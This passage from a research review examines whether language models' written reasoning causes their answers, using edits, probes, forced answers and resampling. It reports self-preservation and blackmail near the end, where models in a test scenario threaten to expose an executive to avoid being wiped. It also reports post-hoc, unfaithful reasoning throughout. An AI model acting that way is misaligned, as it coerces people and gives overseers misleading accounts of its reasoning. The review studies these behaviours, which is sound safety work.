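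Adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than truncating it did on all eight sets. An error may well mislead a model more than a missing sentence does, but the model also rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake, and random sampling alone could have changed some answers. The mistake test also counted any change in the answer, whether or not the error implied the new answer.

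The other two tests examined whether reasoning might help for some reason other than its stated content. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no higher than with no reasoning, although later studies found that filler text can sometimes help. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed almost the same, which is evidence against the idea that the original model's choice of words contained hidden useful information.

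Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended less on the reasoning than a 13-billion-parameter model's did.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) object to this simpler measure. They found a similar trend in some other model families, but part of it came from weak models that tend to pick the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, they divided each score by how often the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected scores closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74% of their variation, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected scores.

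High accuracy can keep such a score low. On ARC Easy, the Anthropic model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Two right answers always match, so its answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. But on OpenBookQA, the same calculation allows them to differ on up to 34%, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the low figure there.

The objection shows that the measure can't distinguish a model that ignored its reasoning from one that used it but would have reached the same answer anyway. It doesn't show that the measure is wrong, since a model that can do without its reasoning may well use it less. Bentham and colleagues did not rerun the truncation and mistake tests, though Lanham and colleagues had found that the simpler measure predicts the results of those tests well.

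### Edits with a known right answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer, so the rule determines what the answer should be after each edit. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In another, it traces a short Python program line by line. For a program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 gives y = 4 and an output of 8. If the trace is changed to y = 7, the output should be 14. The other two tasks are checking claims against a list of sub-questions and checking statements against a table.

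The researchers tested twelve models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. When the model's own steps were right, they introduced an error, and when they were wrong, they corrected them. The model then had to give its answer immediately after the altered steps, without room to comment on them. Let $m$ be the model's steps, $y$ its answer and $C$ the rule, with stars for the versions after the edit. The two main scores are:

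$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i]$$

$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^{*}) = y_i^{*}]$$

The first is the share of cases in which the answer follows from the model's own steps. The second also requires the new answer to follow from the edited steps. These are the averages over the twelve models:

| Task | Answer follows from own steps | Answer follows from edited steps | Both |
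|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Claim checking (AVeriTeC) | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking (TabFact) | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program tracing (CRUXEval) | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is roughly 20 points on three of the four tasks. They take it as a sign that models' answers agree with their steps without depending on them. But some gap would appear even if the answers did depend on the steps, because passing two checks is harder than passing one. A model that applied the rule correctly 70% of the time, whoever had written the steps, would pass both checks about 49% of the time if its errors were independent.

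The first two columns make a fairer comparison. They differ by 5 points on grading and by about 15 on claim checking and program tracing. On table checking, the models did better with the edited steps.

The best evidence that a model was bypassing its steps comes from program tracing. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that followed from its own trace 74% of the time, but from an edited trace only 17% of the time. It could evidently get from a trace to an output, so it most likely worked out the output from the program itself, which was still in the prompt.

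The researchers then let eight of the models pass their steps to a tool that applied the rule for them. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, and they conclude that it had come largely from models making errors when working out what the steps imply. This explanation fits the grading task better than program tracing, where they say capable models bypass the trace. The tool also changes what is being tested, because the model only has to copy the edited steps into the tool call, and the answer then depends on them by design.

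Models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. It may be easier to spoil an answer than to fix it. But the corrections were all made on problems where the model had made an error, which were probably harder, so difficulty could again explain part of the difference.

Telling a model that someone might have altered the steps, and that it should trust them anyway, had mixed results. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share passing both checks from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claim checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited steps raised the share passing both checks to 73% on grading. On claim checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share passing both checks barely changed, at 29%.

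### Edits to agents' plans

The same kind of edit works on models that take actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, a small file system and told them to archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

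Neither model moved the locked file when given its reasoning from the locked version. When the 8-billion-parameter model received its reasoning from the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed made a difference in at most two pairs. The 9-billion-parameter model gave similar results here, but swapping its reasoning had little effect in a harder version of the test, where the lock had changed since the start.

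When Mouseli and Moayedi made a narrower edit, changing only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the action changed in only one pair. They suggest that the action follows the conclusions and plan in the text instead of the facts stated along the way. If so, the unedited plan may have had the same effect as a leftover "= 408" in the multiplication example. The results also show why "the model believes the file is locked" is a poor variable, since someone who recorded only that description would find a large effect from one edit and almost none from the other.

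Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested a 20-billion-parameter model that had to navigate a grid to reach a key, a door and a goal. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt.

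They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when its probability for the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases. Because the sentence asserting the second choice names the move, this experiment shows that the model will follow a stated conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the model acts on the reasoning behind one.

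Some agents depend less on their reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports on models trained to write reasoning and then plan a car's route. Removing the reasoning barely affected the quality of the plans, but removing information about the car and its navigation affected it a lot.

### Two ways to misread the result

The answer can stay the same after an edit even if the model took the edited text into account. After "17 × 4 = 78", the model might write "wait, that should be 68" and still reach the original answer of 408, so the edit changed its later text but not its answer. The model might also correct the error in its hidden states without writing anything about it.

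Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this happens. They changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and let a 9-billion-parameter model continue.

| Questions | Continued correctly without comment | Corrected the error in writing | Carried the error into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
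| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable. A language model sorted the other continuations into the first two columns, and the share it put in the first ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed in every case on whether the error had reached the answer.

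Jia and Mu hold that if the model recovers the right answer, the written reasoning did not determine its output, and that on easy tasks the model ignores its reasoning. The error didn't get through, but a model that rejects a wrong 78 may still have used the correct 68 in the original run. Edits in words the model would not have chosen seem especially likely to trigger such corrections, and *Thought Branches* (2025) warns that these edits can therefore understate the text's influence.

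A changed answer can also mislead. Suppose the researcher changes the first 68 to 78 but leaves "340 + 68 = 408" in place and asks for the answer in a new turn. The transcript is now inconsistent. The model may go back over it, choose between 408 and 418, or start again from the question and make a mistake. Its answer comes partly from rereading a faulty transcript, which it didn't have to do in the original run. Jia and Mu avoid a new turn because it gives the model a chance to work out the answer again from the question, which can hide the effect of the edit.

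Deleting the later text prevents the leftover steps from contradicting the edit, but the question still says 17 × 24, and 78 is the wrong product for 17 × 4. A model that had already computed 408 in its hidden states might follow the written text when it conflicts with that result. There was no such conflict in the original run. An answer of 418 therefore shows that the model's output responds to the number written at that point, but not whether the model would have reached 408 if that number had not been written.

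## When the answer is settled during writing

Researchers can also look for the point at which the answer is settled, without editing the text. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and has so far written only "17 × 20 = 340". If the final answer, 408, is already settled, the remaining steps may be post-hoc reasoning.

"Settled" could mean that a researcher can predict 408 from the hidden states at that point, that the model would answer 408 if someone stopped it there and asked, or that nothing the model writes afterwards affects the answer. Most experiments test the first or second of these, and neither establishes that the later text has no effect. A model that would answer 408 if stopped after 340 might still answer 418 if its next line read "17 × 4 = 78".

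### Probes and forced answers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on runs whose final answers they know, then test the probe on new runs.

The probe has to be simple for its success to mean much. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prefix fixes everything it will write, so running the model to the end would predict the answer perfectly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting such a run from any point must reproduce the same ending. The unchanged answer is therefore no evidence that the model had settled on it early. A linear probe can't carry out the rest of the model's calculation, so if it succeeds, something closely related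 to the answer is probably already present.

Researchers get a forced answer by cutting the reasoning off, adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and letting the model complete the sentence. Lanham and colleagues used this method in their 2023 truncation test. The method shows what the model would answer using the text so far and anything it can work out in its hidden states.

### Before the first word of reasoning

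Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the model had written any reasoning at all. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the hidden states at the final colon. They averaged these over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

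$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe gives a new question a high score if its hidden state points in a similar direction.

They report the probe's success as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a random question the model will answer "yes" a higher score than a random question it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks such pairs correctly gets 1.

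For each model and task, Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
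|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Logical deduction was the clear exception and the task where reasoning helped most. The largest model's accuracy on that task rose from 65% without reasoning to 90% with it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer to logical deduction problems during the reasoning.

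However, a model may already have an answer even when a probe cannot predict it reliably. On logical deduction, the probe at the colon scored only 0.690 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but removing the reasoning changed none of the model's 50 answers. The model could evidently get those answers from the question and the worked examples in the prompt.

In the anachronism results, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the models rarely needed the reasoning, but misleading reasoning changed most of their answers. This is probably because a model computes its final answer at the end, from everything in the prefix, including both the information present at the colon and the written reasoning. The early information is enough when the reasoning is missing, but contradictory reasoning can override it. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that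 the model has it early but can still change it.

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the hidden states at one layer while the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

In steering, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large enough push might disrupt the model and change its answer, so the researchers compared $w$ with random directions of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along the random directions changed some answers, levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Steering along $w$ changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

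So the direction affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model was using an early decision. Cox and colleagues added the push at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from pushing the model towards a particular answer just as it answers.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the model writes out the steps before answering 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 problems to predict each variable's value, then tested it on 2,000 more.

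Kudo and colleagues found that before a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to write, the best probe got the final answer right in only 17% to 36% of cases, depending on the type of problem. Once the model was writing, the best probe reached 95% to 100%. A probe could always recover a value that the problem simply stated, such as B = 2, so the early failure was not just a fault in the method. Eight other models gave similar results. Replacing hidden states at the written steps also changed the final answer, while replacing those at the question had little effect.

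The two studies appear compatible. Most of Cox's tasks require facts or common sense, which a model can often recall without any working, and Cox's probes did worst on the task that does require working. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a study of three model families, supports this. It reports that hidden states at the answer choices record whether the model treats each choice as correct, and that post-hoc reasoning is less common on step-by-step mathematics.

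### The point where the answer stops changing

An answer that is not there at the start may still form well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a model's reasoning. They took the probability of the most likely first token of that answer as the model's confidence, $p_i$, after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise:

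$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every run has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee a sudden change. The evidence for a sudden change is that the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest in 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, on competition mathematics. In some runs, the model was confident of a different answer before the boundary and later dropped it. Those runs were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, confidence stayed high in every run kept for analysis.

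The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Google's Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

These figures exclude the runs where the reasoning was most likely to be post-hoc from the start. Scalena and colleagues dropped every run in which the model could give the correct answer without reasoning, and every run in which reasoning raised its confidence in that answer by less than 0.5. The figures therefore don't show how often a model has its answer before it writes anything. The selection also guarantees that confidence rose by at least 0.5 in every remaining run, but not that most of the rise came in a single sentence.

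A test of the boundary changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by up to five in either direction. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers unchanged, while changing 20% of those after it left 95% unchanged. When half the numbers were changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The two conditions also differed in how much text the model saw. When the changes came before the boundary, it saw only the text up to that point, so it had no intact reasoning to use. When they came after the boundary, it saw the whole text, including the unchanged first part. The 95% therefore shows that the first part is usually enough to produce the answer even with some errors later on. A fairer test of the later text would also put errors in the first part and check whether the model could recover the answer from an intact second part. The later text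 did have some effect, since changing half its numbers changed 28% of answers.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what researchers can predict early about a model's answer with what a reader can see in its text. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and a 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. At many points in each run, they used a probe, forced the model to answer, and gave the text so far to a monitor (another language model). The monitor had to name the answer the model had reached or reply that the text didn't yet indicate one.

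Ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than chance here, presumably because no one position reliably holds the answer in a long text. Boppana and colleagues used probes that apply learned weights to combine the hidden states from all the positions so far.

On MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. A summary score compares how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the text, with a score near zero meaning that they rose at the same rate.

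| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is internally clear. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted one answer, then switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language.

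Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes found the answer to MMLU questions earlier in the largest model than in the smallest.

Scalena and colleagues say that model family matters more than question difficulty, which seems to conflict with the gap between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. But they had removed the questions their models could answer without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found most of the performative text on easy questions like these. The remaining questions may have been too similar in difficulty to show the effect of difficulty.

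A phrase such as "wait" is at best weak evidence that the answer is still open in a particular run. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs on MMLU where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a reconsideration or a sudden realisation, against 4.5% in the other runs. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such phrases usually reflect real uncertainty. But they found that the phrases did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction, and Scalena and colleagues found plenty of hedging after the commitment boundary.

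Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied a similar comparison to nine models and seven sets of problems. They took hidden states from every second layer and converted them directly into next-token probabilities, which the network normally does only after its last layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. On average, this measure matched whether the text had stated the answer yet on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued while the reading from the hidden states barely changed. When they replaced the text at steps that showed only this pattern, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

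The average combines very different results. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, agreement was about 90% for four of the models and between 13% and 25% for the other five. Such a large difference on the same questions suggests that the measure may reflect something besides the timing of the answer. The average also includes steps where the text had already stated the answer but the internal reading was still low, which are not cases of early commitment.

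### The same answer to opposite questions

Other evidence for post-hoc reasoning doesn't require access to hidden states. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, whatever reasons it gives.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs when asked the reverse, whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly compared hemispheres when answering the original question, but when answering the reversed one it sometimes argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

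Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the wrong answers matched the model's broader tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates are hard to interpret.

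The contradictions are good evidence that the model doesn't apply its stated argument consistently, but weaker evidence about when it settled its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording may change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model used the same argument with different facts. In about 18%, it used the same facts with different arguments, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that hidden states partly encode the lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning begins.

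### From an early answer to post-hoc reasoning

The usual argument for post-hoc reasoning has three steps, and each needs its own support. The first is that researchers can predict the answer from an early hidden state. The second is that the model had therefore already chosen that answer, and the third is that the text that followed therefore had no effect on it.

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Kudo and colleagues found that when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got an arithmetic problem wrong, a probe had often detected the correct value at an earlier position, so the right number was apparently available. Cox and colleagues tested whether models use the decoded information by steering along the probe's direction, which worked in the five smaller models. In gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length, their probe also predicted answers about anachronisms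 with an AUC above 0.9, but steering had almost no effect. Either that model relies less on the early information, or this kind of steering doesn't work on it.

Even if the model uses the early information, it may do so through the text it writes. For example, if a question reliably leads a model to write 340 and 68, and these numbers reliably lead it to 408, a researcher could predict 408 from the start even though the model reaches it through the written steps.

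One of the contradictions that Arcuschin and colleagues describe fits this pattern. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the film *Taal* came out later than another Indian film, *Puratchikkaaran*, and then the reverse. It said "yes" to the first question in all 25 runs and to the second in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but put the other film before 1999 in reply to one question and after 1999 in reply to the other. The model may well have leaned towards "yes" before it gave a date. But if that lean led it to invent a convenient date, and the date then led to the answer, which could have happened, the reasoning was both a rationalisation and a cause of the answer.

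Steering produced similar cases. Pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other runs the model wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, it noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected a statement saying so. Cox and colleagues argue that in such runs the answer must have bypassed the text. That seems right for the steered runs, but the push was still acting when the model wrote its answer, so an unsteered model might not do the same. Many of the steered runs were also confused. In a sample of 200 where the answer had flipped, another model judged that 108 contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow.

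Forced answers have another problem, because stopping a model mid-reasoning gives it an input it would rarely see otherwise. The added words prompt it to answer when it might have kept reasoning. Scalena and colleagues call them a "soft intervention" and limit their conclusions to what the model would answer if forced. The interruption can create an answer or hide one the model had already reached. Boppana and colleagues found that in the smaller DeepSeek models, probes improved as the reasoning went on but forced answers did not. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause.

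Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing probabilities without making the model answer. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it fill in a five-line template ending in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token they calculated how much more probable one ending was than the other:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes ending}) - \log P(\text{no ending})$$

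The researchers counted the answer as settled from the first point where $\delta$ clearly favoured the eventual verdict and never switched sides afterwards. Across several versions of the task, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average. In a stricter replication, it came only 3.5 to 14 tokens before. The template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict, so the shortest gaps may mean only that the verdict was settled once the model had written that word. The measure also depends on which wording of the answer the researchers score.

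Zhang and colleagues' definition relies on knowing how the run ended. They also tried to identify the settled answer during the run, by stopping as soon as $\delta$ was large and had kept the same sign for three tokens. The answer identified this way matched the final verdict only about 52% of the time on the even-or-odd questions. The model often clearly favored one answer and later switched to the other.

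This affects how much we can conclude from text written after the answer has settled. Suppose a model reaches 408 and then checks it by working out 408 ÷ 24. If the check passes, the answer stays the same, and a researcher looking back will place the settling point before the check. If the check fails and the model changes its answer, the researcher will place it after the check. Checks that changed the answer therefore tend to come before the settling point, and the text after it consists largely of checks that passed. Such a check can look useless in that run, even if the model would have changed its answer had the division come out wrong.

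## One run compared with many runs

Because models draw their tokens at random, whether a sentence shifts the distribution of answers is a separate question from whether it changed the answer in a particular run. Researchers can answer the first question by running the model many times. The answer to the second also depends on what we assume about the random draws.

### Comparing a hundred endings

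Editing tests often use words that the model would not have written. In resampling, the model supplies the alternatives itself. The researcher goes back to a chosen point in the reasoning and lets the model write on from there many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence S in this way:

1. They kept the text before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each time it wrote some sentence T in place of S and went on to an answer.
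2. They kept the text up to and including S and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first batch, they kept only the runs in which T differed in meaning from S.
4. They compared the answers in those runs with the answers in the second batch.

The second batch for one sentence is also the first batch for the next, so each position needs only 100 new runs.

They compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(a) is the share of runs without S that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with S, then

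$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a model answers 408 in 90% of runs after writing "17 × 20 = 340" and in 60% of runs after writing something else, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a sentence that makes the right answer more likely can have the same score as one that makes it less likely.

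The third step matters because a model often writes much the same sentence again. Suppose it answers correctly in 90% of runs after a certain plan and 40% of runs after any other, and it chooses this plan 80% of the time. Without the filter, the first batch would be right 80% of the time, and the plan would seem to raise accuracy by only 10 points. With the filter, the difference is 50 points. But the filter leaves only about 20 of the 100 runs, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

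They used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. They counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity between the two lists was below 0.8, the median for the pairs in their data. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers left out sentences that came after the point where more than 98% of resampled runs gave the same answer.

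Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, mattered more on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results on the same ten problems. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. The forced answer changes at the point where the model writes down a result, even if an earlier plan had already made that result almost certain.

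One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

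Random noise probably doesn't explain the higher scores for plans. KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between batches tend to raise it, especially when few runs are left after filtering. Filtering left few runs more often for calculations than for plans, so noise should have raised the scores for calculations more.

However, the filter may have made calculations look less important than they were. An embedding model would probably give "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 20 = 350" nearly identical embeddings. The filter would then discard the runs with a different number, which are needed to tell whether the number mattered.

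Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure called advantage, which comes from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of reaching the run's original answer after a step, minus the probability before it:

$$A(s, a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. Advantage can be positive or negative, and calculating it requires no judgement about meaning. But the second probability includes runs where the model writes the same step again, so a step the model nearly always writes will have an advantage close to zero.

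Similarly worded steps can have very different effects. In one geometry problem, a model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

With hundreds of steps in a response, some will seem to matter by chance. Du and colleagues ran the model 50 times from each point. Even if the true probability stays at one half, the estimates at two neighbouring points will typically differ by about 10 percentage points. A test with a 5% error rate, applied separately to 300 steps that have no effect, would flag about 15 of them. To avoid this, the researchers looked for lasting jumps in the whole series of probabilities. They counted a step as consequential only if they were at least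 95% sure that it had shifted the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps were relatively rare, and more common on hard problems than on easy ones.

Their results only partly match the earlier ranking of sentence types. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoning at length, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential in correct responses, but so were calculations. In incorrect responses, the steps most often consequential were those that stated the final answer, a type that had the lowest importance in *Thought Anchors*. This difference may be partly because Bogdan and colleagues left out text written after the answer had settled. The models and measures also differ, so it seems too early to say which types of sentence matter most in general.

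The model may have used a sentence that scores low on either measure. If the model can also reach 408 through 17 × 25, the line "17 × 20 = 340" will get a very low score, even in a run where the model added the 340.

### A check from inside the network

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a second method, attention suppression. They left the finished text unchanged but blocked every later token from attending to one chosen sentence, in all layers. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. This is meant to capture only the direct effect of one sentence on another, because the sentences in between stay the same. Resampling captures the total effect, including any effect that passes through those sentences.

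The comparison used a version of resampling that measures how a sentence S affects a later sentence, rather than the answer. The effect is the probability that the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when S is present, minus the probability that it appears when the model writes something different in place of S. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the line "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

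The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated. The mean rank correlation across the 20 traces was 0.20, where 1 means the two methods rank the sentence pairs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects probably make up more of the total. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Those reasons may explain the low correlation, but they also make each method a weak check on the other.

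Attention suppression puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that the method measures how much the model's predictions changed at the later sentence's position, not the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote.

### Removing an idea that comes back

A model may write an idea again a few lines after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues removed the idea each time it returned. They resampled from the original sentence and searched the new text for the sentence that matched it most closely. If the match was close enough, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the new text contained no close match. The number of rounds this took is the original sentence's resilience.

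They then calculated importance using only runs in which the idea never came back:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(A \mid T_j \not\approx S \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;P(A \mid S)\big]$$

Here i is the position of S, and the condition says that no sentence from that point on resembles it.

They applied this to a scenario where a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe and replace the assistant, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. In their reasoning before the threat, they often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to state their motive. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

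Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds. Their importance was between about 0.001 and 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were otherwise 50%, that would mean a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, mattered more. The simpler measure, which allows the idea to return later, had shown little difference between types of sentence.

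Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, though they call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part. The experiment removed the sentences but left the threat of being wiped in the prompt, where it could still influence the model's plans through its hidden states. The result is good evidence that writing about survival had little effect on the decision, but not that the threat itself had little effect.

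### The model's own words and borrowed ones

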